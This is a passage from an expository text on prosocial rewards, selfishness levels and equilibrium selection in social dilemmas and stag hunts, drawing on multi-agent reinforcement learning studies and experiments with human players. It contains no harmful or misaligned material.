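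Intermediate cases behave much like the cyclical one. When every player affects every other, but the effect halves with each step around the circle, the share that players can keep falls only to 3/7 in very large groups. Players need to share only with their immediate neighbours, because players further away have their own neighbours to reward them.

Targeted sharing doesn't help when one player depends on everyone. In a game where a "tycoon" interacts with all the other players and they interact only with the tycoon, the tycoon has to reward each of them for cooperating. With seven players, the largest share of their own rewards that all seven can keep at once is a third, the same as under equal sharing.

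The same reasoning applies to prosocial rewards, except that the weight has to go on the players the agent's actions affect. Averaging over the whole group wastes some of it on players they don't affect.

### Why an infinite selfishness level can mean a small loss

Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for the tragedy of the commons, but this does not necessarily mean that concern for others cannot help. In their version, each player takes a fraction x of a shared resource. If the players take X in total, each receives x(1 − X), or nothing if X exceeds 1. Welfare is X(1 − X), which peaks at 0.25 when the players together take half of the resource.

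Two selfish users take too much. If one takes y, the other does best by taking (1 − y)/2, so at equilibrium each takes 1/3. Together they use 2/3 of the resource, and welfare is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.222.

If we add total welfare once to each player's payoff, so that a = 1, a player's objective becomes x(1 − X) + X(1 − X) = (x + X)(1 − X). Taking slightly more raises the first factor twice as fast as it lowers the second, so the player stops when 2(1 − X) = x + X. With two identical players, X = 2x, which gives x = 2/7. Together they use 4/7 of the resource, or about 0.571, and welfare is 4/7 × 3/7, or about 0.245.

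| Multiple a of total welfare | Prosocial weight α | Share of resource used | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.571 | 0.245 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.513 | 0.2498 |
| infinite | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

A moderate weight therefore removes most of the loss, raising welfare from 89 per cent of the maximum with selfish users to 98 per cent when a = 1. The benefit is greater in larger groups. Ten selfish users take 10/11 of the resource and achieve welfare of 0.083, while ten users with a = 1 take about 0.645 of it and achieve 0.229.

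The level is infinite because welfare hardly changes near its maximum. Suppose both players take 1/4 and one of them then takes 0.01 more. That player gains 0.0024, while the pair loses only 0.0001, so a would have to be at least 24 to prevent it. For an extra 0.001, a would have to be at least 249. As the extra amount shrinks, the required a grows without limit. Apt and Schäfer's measure requires an exactly optimal outcome, so it treats a tiny loss the same as a large one.

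The level is also infinite in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. With suitable units, the firms' profits follow the same formula as payoffs in the commons, so the numbers in the table also apply to two firms. But welfare here counts only the firms' profits, not what customers gain from low prices. Firms that care about each other's profits produce less and charge more, as a cartel would. Willis and colleagues warn that cooperation within a group can harm outsiders, and give collusion between firms as an example.

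In Bertrand competition, by contrast, an infinite level does mean that partial concern achieves nothing. Two firms sell the same product, and the one with the lower price serves the whole market. If they charge the same price, they split the profit. At any price above cost, a firm that cuts its price by a tiny amount roughly doubles its own profit and barely changes the total, so the cut is worthwhile for any finite a. The only equilibrium is therefore to sell at cost, with zero profit for both. Giving the other firm's profit equal weight would make the highest joint profit an equilibrium, but any smaller weight recovers none of it.

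A game's selfishness level can be infinite because the players disagree only about how to divide a fixed total. In one of Apt and Schäfer's examples, two players choose heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Each player can also choose a third option, which makes both lose 1. The only equilibrium without randomising is for both to choose the third option. Every heads-or-tails outcome has a total of 0, the best possible, but the loser always gains by switching between heads and tails. Adding a multiple of the total to each player's payoff can't change that, because the total is the same after the switch. If randomising is allowed, the selfishness level is 0, because it is an equilibrium for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, and this gives the best possible total.

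### A prosocial agent among selfish partners

Whether an agent passes the thresholds depends only on its own weight, so an agent above both cooperates even with a selfish partner. This is why Ann, with α = 1/2, earned 0 while the selfish Bob earned 4. Further learning would not change her behaviour, because she values being exploited at 2 and mutual defection at 1. Her cooperation raises the pair's welfare from 2 under mutual defection to 4, but Bob gets all 4 and has no reason to stop defecting.

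In the running dilemma, any weight large enough to make an agent cooperate with a cooperator also makes it cooperate with a defector, so no weight makes it cooperate only with cooperators. In games where the fear threshold is higher than the greed threshold, an agent with a weight between the two cooperates only if it expects its partner to cooperate.

Salahshour and Couzin show that such conditional cooperators can protect cooperation. They simulated 10,000 agents whose offspring inherit their prosocial weights, with occasional random mutations. All the agents started out selfish. Random pairs played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, and each agent's chance of reproducing depended on its payoff without the prosocial part.

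When R was below 4, the greed threshold was higher than the fear threshold, so no conditional cooperators could exist and defectors dominated. When R was above 4, cooperation evolved, but the population cycled. Conditional cooperators sometimes failed to cooperate with each other, so unconditional cooperators earned more and spread. Defectors then exploited the unconditional cooperators and multiplied until conditional cooperators, who defected against them, had the advantage again.

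In Chicken, by contrast, agents evolved weights at the greed threshold. Agents that cared less about others lost out when they confronted each other, and selfish agents could exploit those that cared more.

These results depend on each agent knowing its partner's weight before they play. Salahshour and Couzin acknowledge this and suggest the assumption may hold in small groups or where agents have reputations. A designer who releases an agent among strangers usually can't rely on the assumption.

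An agent can instead respond to what its partner does. The classic example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies the partner's last move. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) extends the idea to games where cooperation takes a long sequence of moves rather than a single labelled action.

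Before it meets its partner, their agent learns a cooperative policy by training with a copy of itself on the sum of both players' rewards, and a defecting policy by training on its own reward alone. It starts the game with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game with and without the departure to estimate how much the partner gained. Once the total gain exceeds a set limit, the agent defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperating.

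Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this agent in Coins, a game in which two players collect coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table gives average points per game.

| Policy | Score with a copy of itself | Loss against a defector, compared with defecting | What a partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting |
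|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Conditional cooperator | 63 | 16 | 33 |

The conditional cooperator did nearly as well with a copy of itself as the unconditional cooperator did with its own copy, and it lost far less to a defector. It also made cooperation the better choice for its partner. A simpler agent, which defected for the rest of the game after any unexpected move, scored only 2 points with a copy of itself, because it treated harmless variations as defection.

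The researchers then trained a new, selfish learner against each type of agent. The learner came to exploit the unconditional cooperator but cooperated with the conditional one, so both players earned more. They ran this test only in Coins, because training was unstable in their other game, a modified version of Pong.

Selfish learners could in principle discover conditional cooperation through repeated play, but Lerer and Peysakhovich found that they usually don't. In their experiments, pairs of simple learners played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could remember the previous round. The learners cooperated reliably only when defecting on a cooperator earned a lower reward than mutual cooperation, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma. Prosocial training is therefore useful even for an agent that will face selfish partners, because it provides the cooperative policy that the agent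 follows as long as its partner cooperates.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's method requires that the agent can simulate the game, that enough time remains for punishment to matter, and that the players agree on what cooperation looks like. If several ways to cooperate divide the gains differently, the agent may punish a partner that was trying to cooperate in another way.

A binding transfer of reward works even in a single round. Ann won Bob's cooperation earlier by promising him half of her reward, but anything above a third is enough, because cooperating lowers his own reward by 1 and raises hers by 3. If she promises slightly more than a third, she still defects and gets about 2.67, while Bob gets about 1.33. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. If both players promise more than a quarter, both cooperate and receive 3. Each can promise less because giving away part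 of their own reward also makes defecting less profitable.

Willis and colleagues leave open how to make such promises binding. They mention legal contracts, smart contracts (computer code that carries out an agreement automatically) and artificial agents that act through programs the other side can inspect in advance. The calculation also becomes impractical for large groups without a simple structure. The time their algorithm needed to find the best transfers roughly tripled with each additional player and reached 86 seconds for 17 players.

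Transfers can also be hard to agree on when the stakes are unequal. Willis and colleagues multiply one player's rewards in the running dilemma by 3, so that mutual cooperation gives 9 to one player and 3 to the other. If both players keep the same share of their own rewards, cooperation is best for both only if that share is at most half. The richer player needs to pass on only a small part of its reward to secure the other's cooperation, but if it keeps the rest, it has a reason to defect. If the rest goes to the poorer player, both finish with 6, and the richer player may object. Willis and colleagues suggest giving the surplus to a neutral party, which would return it only to players who cooperated. For example, it could give 2 to each, so that they finish with 8 and 4.

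## Prosocial rewards in stag hunts

In the running stag hunt, no prosocial weight up to 1/2 makes an agent hunt if it knows its partner will forage. But agents that are still learning don't know what their partner will do. With a prosocial reward, an agent can be less sure that its partner will hunt and still prefer to hunt.

### The belief threshold of a prosocial agent

Suppose an agent with weight α believes that its partner will hunt with probability q. If the partner hunts, hunting beats foraging by R − (1 − α)T − αS. If the partner forages, hunting falls short of foraging by P − (1 − α)S − αT. On average, hunting is better when

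q > [P − S − α(T − S)] / (R + P − T − S).

At α = 0, this is a selfish agent's threshold. The denominator doesn't depend on α, because a prosocial reward moves T and S towards each other by equal amounts and leaves their sum unchanged. The numerator shrinks as α grows, because T is larger than S.

In the running stag hunt, the threshold is 0.75 × (1 − α). It is 0.75 for a selfish agent, 0.5 at α = 1/3, and 0.375 for an agent that weighs both rewards equally (α = 1/2). The equal-weight agent values hunting alone at −0.5 instead of −2, because its partner still gets mushrooms. It also values foraging while its partner hunts alone at −0.5 instead of 1, because the stag gores the partner. Hunting therefore beats foraging by 2.5 rather than 1 if the partner hunts, and trails it by 1.5 rather than 3 if the partner forages.

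Foraging together is still an equilibrium. With equal weights, each forager values this outcome at 1, and switching to hunting alone lowers that value to −0.5. As the fear threshold implies, equal weights remove this bad equilibrium only if T + S is at least 2P, which is true in the stag hunt of Willis and colleagues but not in the running example.

Equal weights always make hunting risk dominant in a generalised stag hunt, however dangerous it is to hunt alone. An agent that counts both rewards equally values the two mismatched outcomes the same, whichever agent is the lone hunter. If its partner is equally likely to hunt or forage, those outcomes cancel out, and the agent hunts because R is larger than P. With a payoff of −8 for hunting alone, equal weights lower the threshold, the probability of the partner hunting above which the agent does better to hunt, from 0.9 to 0.45.

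This reverses the long-run prediction of Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, in which selfish agents spend almost all their time foraging. If everyone has α = 1/2, a population of a hundred needs about 38 accidents rather than 75 to switch from foraging to hunting, and about 63 rather than 25 to switch back. When accidents are rare, the population therefore spends most of its time hunting.

### One prosocial agent or two

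Peysakhovich and Lerer introduced the claim that prosocial agents do better than selfish ones in stag hunts. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston had already shown in 2008 that the basin of attraction of mutual hunting changes when both players maximise their joint reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied the case where a designer controls only one of the two agents and the other keeps learning selfishly.

They prove that in a generalised stag hunt, the basin of attraction of mutual hunting grows with either player's prosocial weight. They also prove that at some weight no greater than 1, a single prosocial agent is enough to make mutual hunting the only outcome learning can converge to.

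Prosocial weights don't create new equilibria. Mutual hunting remains an equilibrium at any weight, because R is the highest payoff for both players. An outcome where only one player hunts is never an equilibrium, because the forager would gain by joining in. That leaves the two original equilibria, and the belief threshold is the boundary between their basins. The threshold falls as α rises, so the basin of mutual hunting grows. The threshold reaches zero at α = (P − S)/(T − S), the weight that removes fear. From that weight upward, the agent hunts whatever it believes about its partner, and since R exceeds T, even a selfish partner then does best by hunting.

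The theorem's second part is weaker than it sounds, because in the running stag hunt example it requires a weight of 1, which means the agent ignores its own reward entirely. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against weights above 1/2, and within that limit the theorem guarantees only that a pair is more likely to end up hunting. The same reasoning extends to two-player games with more than two actions, as long as every pair of actions forms a generalised stag hunt.

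How much more likely depends on how the agents learn. Golman and Page note that in a single large population choosing between two actions, the learning rule makes no difference, because the threshold alone determines the outcome. In a pair, the learning rule can matter, because one agent may start above its threshold and the other below. The table gives the results for the running stag hunt example, assuming that starting beliefs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that after each round both agents' beliefs move the same small fraction of the way towards what their partner just did.

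| Agents with α = 1/2 | Both start above their thresholds | Both start below | Pair ends up hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 56% | 8% |
| One | 16% | 28% | 31% |
| Both | 39% | 14% | 78% |

In the belief model, one prosocial agent almost quadruples the chance of hunting, and a second still adds a lot. Peysakhovich and Lerer found a smaller difference between one and two. They trained pairs of agents on the running stag hunt by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely when it earns more than the agent's other actions, and varied the payoff for hunting alone. Selfish pairs did badly when that payoff was low. One prosocial agent was almost as good as two, although even two did not guarantee that the pair would hunt.

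A selfish partner follows a hunter because it gains by doing so, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would exploit the prosocial agent. Even in a stag hunt, the partner must be able to learn to follow. Suppose it keeps choosing at random and hunts half the time. An agent with α = 1/2 hunts, because 0.5 is above its threshold of 0.375, and earns 0 on average instead of the 1 it would earn by foraging. The partner gains 2, so the pair is better off, but a designer who cares only about its own agent's reward would do better to keep that agent selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the same advice for partners that don't adapt.

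### Stag hunts on networks

With more than two players, a single agent's influence depends on whom it plays with. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five agents play the stag hunt on a network, where each agent chose one action to use with all its neighbours. They used a star network, in which four outer agents were connected only to a central one, and a full network, in which all five were connected to each other.

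In the star network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. In the fully connected network, making one agent prosocial had little effect, and even making several prosocial sometimes didn't help.

The belief threshold explains the contrast. An outer agent on the star has only one neighbour, so once the centre hunts reliably, every outer agent does best by hunting. A selfish agent on the full network has four neighbours. In the running stag hunt, it prefers to hunt only if more than three quarters of them do, which means all four, so one committed hunter among them isn't enough. Similarly, one prosocial agent in an outer position of the star isn't enough to get the centre to hunt, because it is only one of the centre's four neighbours.

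### The weak-link game

In the weak-link game, even a group of only prosocial agents failed. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, which is subtracted from their payoff. Each player then receives A times the lowest effort in the group, where A is the project's multiplier. If A is greater than 1, any effort level that all five share is an equilibrium. Raising your effort alone reduces your payoff without raising the minimum, while cutting it alone lowers the minimum and loses you more than the effort you save. In the best equilibrium, everyone chooses 5.

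Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents on this game with different multipliers and different numbers of prosocial agents. The agents coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium even when the multiplier was high and five of them were prosocial.

A version with only two effort levels shows why. Each player either works, at a cost of 1, or doesn't, and everyone receives A only if all five work. In these experiments the prosocial objective combined an agent's own reward with the average reward of the whole group, including its own. An agent's cost therefore counts with weight 1 − α on its own account and α/5 as part of the average, which is 1 − 0.8α in total. The benefit counts in full, because everybody receives the same A. If each of the other four works with probability q, independently of the others, all four work with probability q⁴. Working is then worthwhile when

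q⁴ ≥ (1 − 0.8α) / A.

The table gives the smallest q that satisfies this.

| Multiplier A | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 (counts all five equally) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

A prosocial weight of α = 1/2 reduces the effective cost of working by 40 per cent, but it reduces the required trust in each partner by only 12 per cent, because the chance that all four partners work is the fourth power of the chance that each one does. Untrained agents act more or less at random. If each works half the time, all four partners work with probability 1/16, so a selfish agent needs a multiplier of 16 for working to be worthwhile. An agent with α = 1/2 still needs 9.6.

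The full game with six effort levels is harder still. Suppose A = 5 and the other four agents choose their effort at random. The chance that all four choose at least 2 is about 20 per cent, and at least 3 about 6 per cent. A prosocial agent with α = 1/2 does best by choosing 2, only one level above a selfish agent's best choice of 1. If all five then settle on 2, the group stays there because no agent can raise the minimum alone.

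### Stag hunts that take many steps

In the games so far, hunting is a single labelled action. Peysakhovich and Lerer also built four two-player games in which agents have to learn from screen images what hunting consists of. Three of the games take place on a 5 × 5 grid, and the fourth, Escalation Pong, is a modified Atari game.

| Game | Cooperating | Playing safe | Danger of cooperating alone |
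|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | step on the stag together, for 5 points each | collect plants, for 1 point each | the stag gores the lone hunter, who loses points |
| Harvest | wait until a plant matures, when picking it gives both players 2 | pick it young, for 1 point | the partner picks the young plant |
| Escalation | keep stepping onto the marked square together, for 1 point each per step | stop early | the partner leaves, and the penalty grows with the length of the streak |
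| Escalation Pong | keep the ball in play, for 1 point each per hit | let the ball drop early | the partner drops it, and the penalty grows with the number of hits |

Agents started with random policies and learned by playing 200,000 to 500,000 games with each other, depending on the environment. The researchers compared pairs with zero, one, or two prosocial agents at different levels of risk. They measured the payoff of the agent that the designer controls, excluding any extra reward it received for its partner's reward.

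As in the simple game, more risk generally led to less cooperation, and prosocial rewards led to more. The effect was weakest in Markov Stag Hunt, and in Harvest when the risk was extremely high. In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and prosociality because a pair can cooperate for slightly more or less time. In the other two games, a pair ended up either always cooperating or never cooperating.

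One prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this to what the agents experience while they still move at random. In Harvest, a wandering agent will often come across a mature plant by chance, especially if plants spend most of their lives mature. Once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait as well. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag moves towards the closer agent, which is likely to bump into it while the partner is elsewhere. Agents therefore mostly meet the stag alone at first, and even a prosocial one learns to keep away. If both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to help the other.

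Harvest and Markov Stag Hunt also have different payoffs. In a simplified version of Harvest, two players can both reach a single young plant. If both rush for it, each gets it half the time, for an average of 0.5. If only one rushes, that player gets 1 and the other gets nothing. If both wait, each gets 2, ignoring the chance that the plant dies first. So R = 2, T = 1, P = 0.5 and S = 0, which makes T + S equal to 2P. An agent that weights both players' rewards equally loses nothing by waiting, even if the other rushes, because it values the point equally whoever gets it. In Markov Stag Hunt, a lone hunter's injury does nothing for the partner, so some fear remains at any weight up to 1/2.

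Features of a game that don't affect its equilibria can therefore decide which equilibrium agents learn. Changing how long plants stay young doesn't change the payoff from always waiting or always rushing, but it changes what agents earn by wandering randomly. In a variant of Markov Stag Hunt where the stag ran away, agents never learned to hunt, because they rarely stepped on it at the same moment while exploring. A prosocial reward can reinforce hunting together only if agents sometimes succeed at it during exploration.

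### Letting selfish agents give gifts

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, object that making agents prosocial assumes someone can change what they want. The objection matters most when the plan is to change every agent, since designers can always change their own. Wang and colleagues leave all the agents selfish. Along with hunting or foraging, an agent can give the other a fixed amount of its reward.

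They prove that gifting adds no new equilibria to a one-shot game, apart from those in which players randomise. Giving a gift lowers the giver's reward by the same amount whatever the others do, so a selfish agent always does better by keeping it. Agents that have finished learning therefore don't give gifts, so gifting can only help during training.

Wang and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate how much reward each action will bring. They used the running stag hunt example and two versions in which an agent loses more by hunting alone. A gift was worth 10, and they ran each setting 1,024 times.

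| Payoff for hunting alone | Selfish belief threshold | Threshold at α = 1/2 | Runs that ended in hunting, without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 0.875 | 0.44 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped when the penalty for hunting alone was large, but made outcomes slightly worse in the running example. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder, which matters more when the risk is low. Even with gifts, about four runs in five ended in foraging. On full networks with a payoff of −6 for hunting alone, gifts raised the share of runs that ended in hunting from 7.8 to 12.1 per cent with three players and from 5.1 to 7.4 per cent with four. These comparisons are with selfish agents that couldn't give gifts, so they don't show whether gifts work better than prosocial rewards.

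Wang and colleagues argue that gifting helps because gifts early in training reduce the risk of hunting. A gift of 10 leaves a lone hunter with 4 instead of a loss of 6. But in a one-shot game, a partner who gives a gift does so whether the other agent hunts or forages, and a forager who receives it has 11, so the gift doesn't change which action earns more on average against a given partner. The improvement must therefore come from the path that learning takes, so it is harder to predict than the effect of a prosocial weight, which lowers the belief threshold directly.

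### How people play

People also get stuck in bad equilibria. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had people play a weak-link game with effort levels from 1 to 7. Each player received 0.6 plus 0.2 times the group's lowest effort, minus 0.1 times their own. Each player earned 1.3 if everyone chose 7 and 0.7 if everyone chose 1.

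Chen and Chen, in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection* (2011), summarise the results of Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's experiments. Groups of 14 to 16 people mostly ended up at the lowest effort after ten rounds. Pairs reached the highest effort, and so did large groups when effort cost nothing. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about what the others will do, and notes that traditional ways of choosing among equilibria don't explain it.

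The payoffs in the weak-link game suggest that concern for others would have done little in the large groups. Suppose each player in a group of fifteen chooses either the highest or the lowest effort. A selfish player should choose the highest only if each of the others is at least 95 per cent likely to choose it. If the player puts half the weight on the others' average reward, the threshold falls only to 91 per cent. In a pair, the same weight lowers it from 50 to 25 per cent.

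Chen and Chen tested whether people become more willing to take the risk when they feel that they belong together. In their game, two players each choose an effort between 110 and 170, and each receives the lower of the two efforts minus 0.75 times their own. Goeree and Holt found in 2005 that people playing this game drift towards the lowest effort, but move towards the highest when the multiplier is 0.25 instead of 0.75. As in the running stag hunt, a selfish player gains from raising effort only if the partner's effort is at least 75 per cent likely to be higher, and putting weight α on the partner's payoff multiplies this threshold by 1 − α. Chen and Chen's model assumes that learning tends to lead to the equilibrium with the largest basin of attraction. It predicts high effort once α exceeds 1/3, which is also the weight at which hunting becomes risk dominant in the running example.

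The experiment had 216 participants, nearly all students, in sessions of twelve. In some sessions, participants joined a red or a green group by drawing a coloured card and did nothing else with their group before the game. In others, group members also chatted online to work out which of two painters had made a pair of pictures. Everyone then played 50 rounds, with a new random partner each time. Some participants played only with their own group and others only with the other group, while control participants belonged to no group.

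Effort in the control sessions drifted downwards, as in Goeree and Holt's experiment. Drawing a card made no significant difference. But people who had solved the painting problem together and then played within their group chose efforts about 24 units higher than the controls, on a scale 60 units wide. Effort moved towards the maximum in all three of these sessions. Solving the problem together and then playing against the other group had no effect.

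This fits the prosocial account, but Chen and Chen didn't measure how much participants cared about each other's earnings. Talking to people might also make them seem more predictable, which would raise a player's belief q instead of lowering the threshold. Either change would raise effort. Chen and Chen also point out that participants in their own-group sessions met the same five people repeatedly, while controls could meet any of eleven, which may have contributed to the difference.

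*Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation* instead compares the choices of people who differ in how much they value others' gains. Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos (2020) had 436 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's platform for paid online tasks, play a single stag hunt. Each player earned 40 cents if both hunted, 5 cents for hunting alone, and 25 cents for foraging, whatever the partner did. A selfish player should therefore hunt if the partner is at least 57 per cent likely to hunt. About 63 per cent of players hunted.

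Each participant then chose between giving three people, including themselves, 13 cents each, and giving one of the others 23 cents and the other two people 13 each. The participant got 13 cents either way. The researchers described the option with the larger total to half the participants as generous and to the other half as unfair. People who chose the larger total were more likely to have hunted, but only when the researchers had called it unfair. In that group, 73 per cent of those who chose it had hunted, compared with 59 per cent of the rest. When the researchers called it generous, the figures were 61 and 63 per cent.

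Capraro and colleagues conclude that people cooperate in a stag hunt mainly because they prefer efficiency. They argue that only someone with a strong preference for efficiency would choose the larger total even when it is labelled "unfair". That is plausible, but their evidence is a correlation in one half of the sample, which is too weak to support the claim in their title. The finding that people see the stag hunt as less of a moral question than the prisoner's dilemma is more secure. In a separate sample of 87 people, 61 per cent called hunting the morally right choice, compared with 81 per cent for cooperating in the dilemma in an earlier study.

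A more direct test is to remove the other person's reward and see whether people still cooperate. Cox, Karam and Murphy (2017), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, had 44 students play a stag hunt with each other. Another 49 played against choices that the first group had already made, knowing that nobody would receive the other player's payoff. They faced the same uncertainty about the other player's choice, but their own choices could not affect anyone else's payoff. Cooperation was about as common among those with a real partner (35 of 44, or 80 per cent) as among those without one (38 of 49, or 78 per cent).

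Concern for others evidently made little difference in that game, but it could have changed few people's choices. The payoffs were R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so a selfish player should cooperate if the partner is more than a third likely to do so. A prosocial weight above 1/3 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does, but that changes the choice only of people who expect the partner to cooperate less than a third of the time. Nearly four in five people cooperated, so few can have had good reason to be that pessimistic. Cox and colleagues estimate that they would have needed over 5,000 participants per group to detect a difference as small as the one they observed. The same test in Chen and Chen's game would be more informative, because a weight of 1/2 would affect anyone whose trust in their partner lies between 37.5 and 75 per cent.

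## When partial concern turns a dilemma into a coordination problem

In the running prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear disappear at the same prosocial weight, 1/4. Below that weight both agents defect, and above it both cooperate. In many other dilemmas, one of these reasons to defect disappears at a lower weight than the other. Agents whose weight lies between the two thresholds play a different kind of game and can fail in a different way.

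The greed threshold, (T − R)/(T − S), and the fear threshold, (P − S)/(T − S), have the same denominator, so the one with the smaller numerator is lower. Greed therefore disappears first if T + S < R + P, and fear disappears first if T + S > R + P.

Comparing T + S with R + P shows which cooperator adds more to the pair's total payoff. That total is 2P when nobody cooperates, T + S when one player does, and 2R when both do. The second cooperator therefore adds more than the first if T + S is less than R + P, and less if T + S is greater.

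| Payoffs | Total with 0, 1 and 2 cooperators | Greed threshold | Fear threshold | Game between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | 2, 4, 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | none |
| T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = −1 | 4, 3, 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | stag hunt |
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | 2, 5, 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Chicken |

### When greed disappears first

In the second game, a lone cooperator loses more than its partner gains, so cooperation raises the pair's total reward only when both agents cooperate. At α = 0.3, an agent values exploiting a cooperator at 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation. It values being exploited at 0.5, still less than the 2 it gets from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria.

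The belief threshold is (3 − 5α)/2. The last column below gives the chance that both agents start above it if their starting beliefs are uniform between 0 and 1.

| α | Value of exploiting | Value of being exploited | Belief threshold | Both start above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 | −0.5 | none: defecting is always better | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
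| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 56% |

The price of stability falls from 1.5 to 1 at α = 0.2, so by Apt and Schäfer's standard the dilemma is solved there. But an agent with that weight cooperates only if it is certain that its partner will. The price of anarchy stays at 1.5 for every weight up to 1/2, because the fear threshold is 0.6. Above α = 0.2, extra weight on the partner makes the good equilibrium easier to reach, as it does in an ordinary stag hunt.

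(Above α = 0.4 the game no longer meets the definition of a generalised stag hunt, because an agent then values defecting on a cooperator at less than mutual defection. It resembles the two colleagues choosing a program, since a mismatch is bad for both.)

Unlike in a real stag hunt, one prosocial agent can't get a selfish partner to cooperate. A selfish partner gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating with one, so it always defects. The prosocial agent learns this and defects too, even at α = 1/2. Both agents have to pass the greed threshold before they have a coordination problem.

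### When fear disappears first

In the third game, the first cooperator raises the total payoff from 2 to 5 and the second raises it only to 6. At α = 0.3, an agent values exploiting its partner at 3.5, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and values being exploited at 1.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, as in Chicken.

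In either one-sided equilibrium the total is 5, so the price of stability is 1.2, down from 3 for selfish agents. The defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, which is less than the 1 that each would have earned if both were selfish. The agents care about each other equally, and their initial beliefs determine which of them gets nothing. The agent that more strongly expects its partner to cooperate defects.

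In another equilibrium, each agent cooperates with probability 5α − 1. At α = 0.3 they cooperate half the time, and the average total is 4.5. The probability reaches 1 at α = 0.4, and above that weight both agents always cooperate.

Salahshour and Couzin's evolutionary simulations used the same T, P and S, and defectors dominated whenever R was below 4. This may be because an agent with a weight of 0.3 cooperates with a defector and earns 0, while a selfish agent would defect and earn 1. The cooperating agent therefore leaves fewer offspring.

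### Disliking unequal rewards

Prosocial rewards are not the only way to model concern for others. In a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, people dislike gaps between their own reward and other people's. For two players, the objective is

own reward − λ × (amount behind the other) − β × (amount ahead of the other).

Here λ measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. R and P don't change, because neither player is ahead when both choose the same action. T becomes T − β(T − S), and S becomes S − λ(T − S).

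Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if β is at least (T − R)/(T − S), which is the same as the greed threshold. Mutual defection always remains an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone cooperator gets less than P and disliking being behind can only make that worse. So inequity aversion can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, but it can't make cooperation dominant, whatever the payoffs.

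A prosocial agent has the same objective as an inequity-averse one with β = α and λ = −α. It dislikes being ahead of its partner but likes its partner being ahead, and this second preference removes fear.

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, use λ = 2 and β = 0.6. These values come from Fehr and Schmidt, who argue that many experiments fit a population in which some people have these parameters and the rest are selfish. The table gives the belief thresholds these values imply in three games from earlier sections.

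| Game | Selfish (λ = β = 0) | Dislikes being ahead (β = 0.6) | Dislikes both (λ = 2, β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (running) | always defect | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Stag hunt (running) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Chicken | do the opposite | always cooperate | 0.86 |

In the stag hunt, the effects of disliking being ahead and disliking being behind nearly cancel out. In Chicken, disliking being ahead is enough to make both drivers swerve. But disliking being behind brings back the danger that neither will, because a driver who would hate to be the only one to swerve has a reason to drive on that a selfish driver doesn't have.

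Disliking being behind can help when players are able to punish, since it gives them a reason to do so. Willis and colleagues mention learning agents that benefit in this way.

### Repeating the dilemma

Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even when neither player cares about the other. Suppose that after each round of the running dilemma, the same two players play again with probability 0.5, for an average of two rounds. Each player either always defects or plays a strategy called Grim, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for good.

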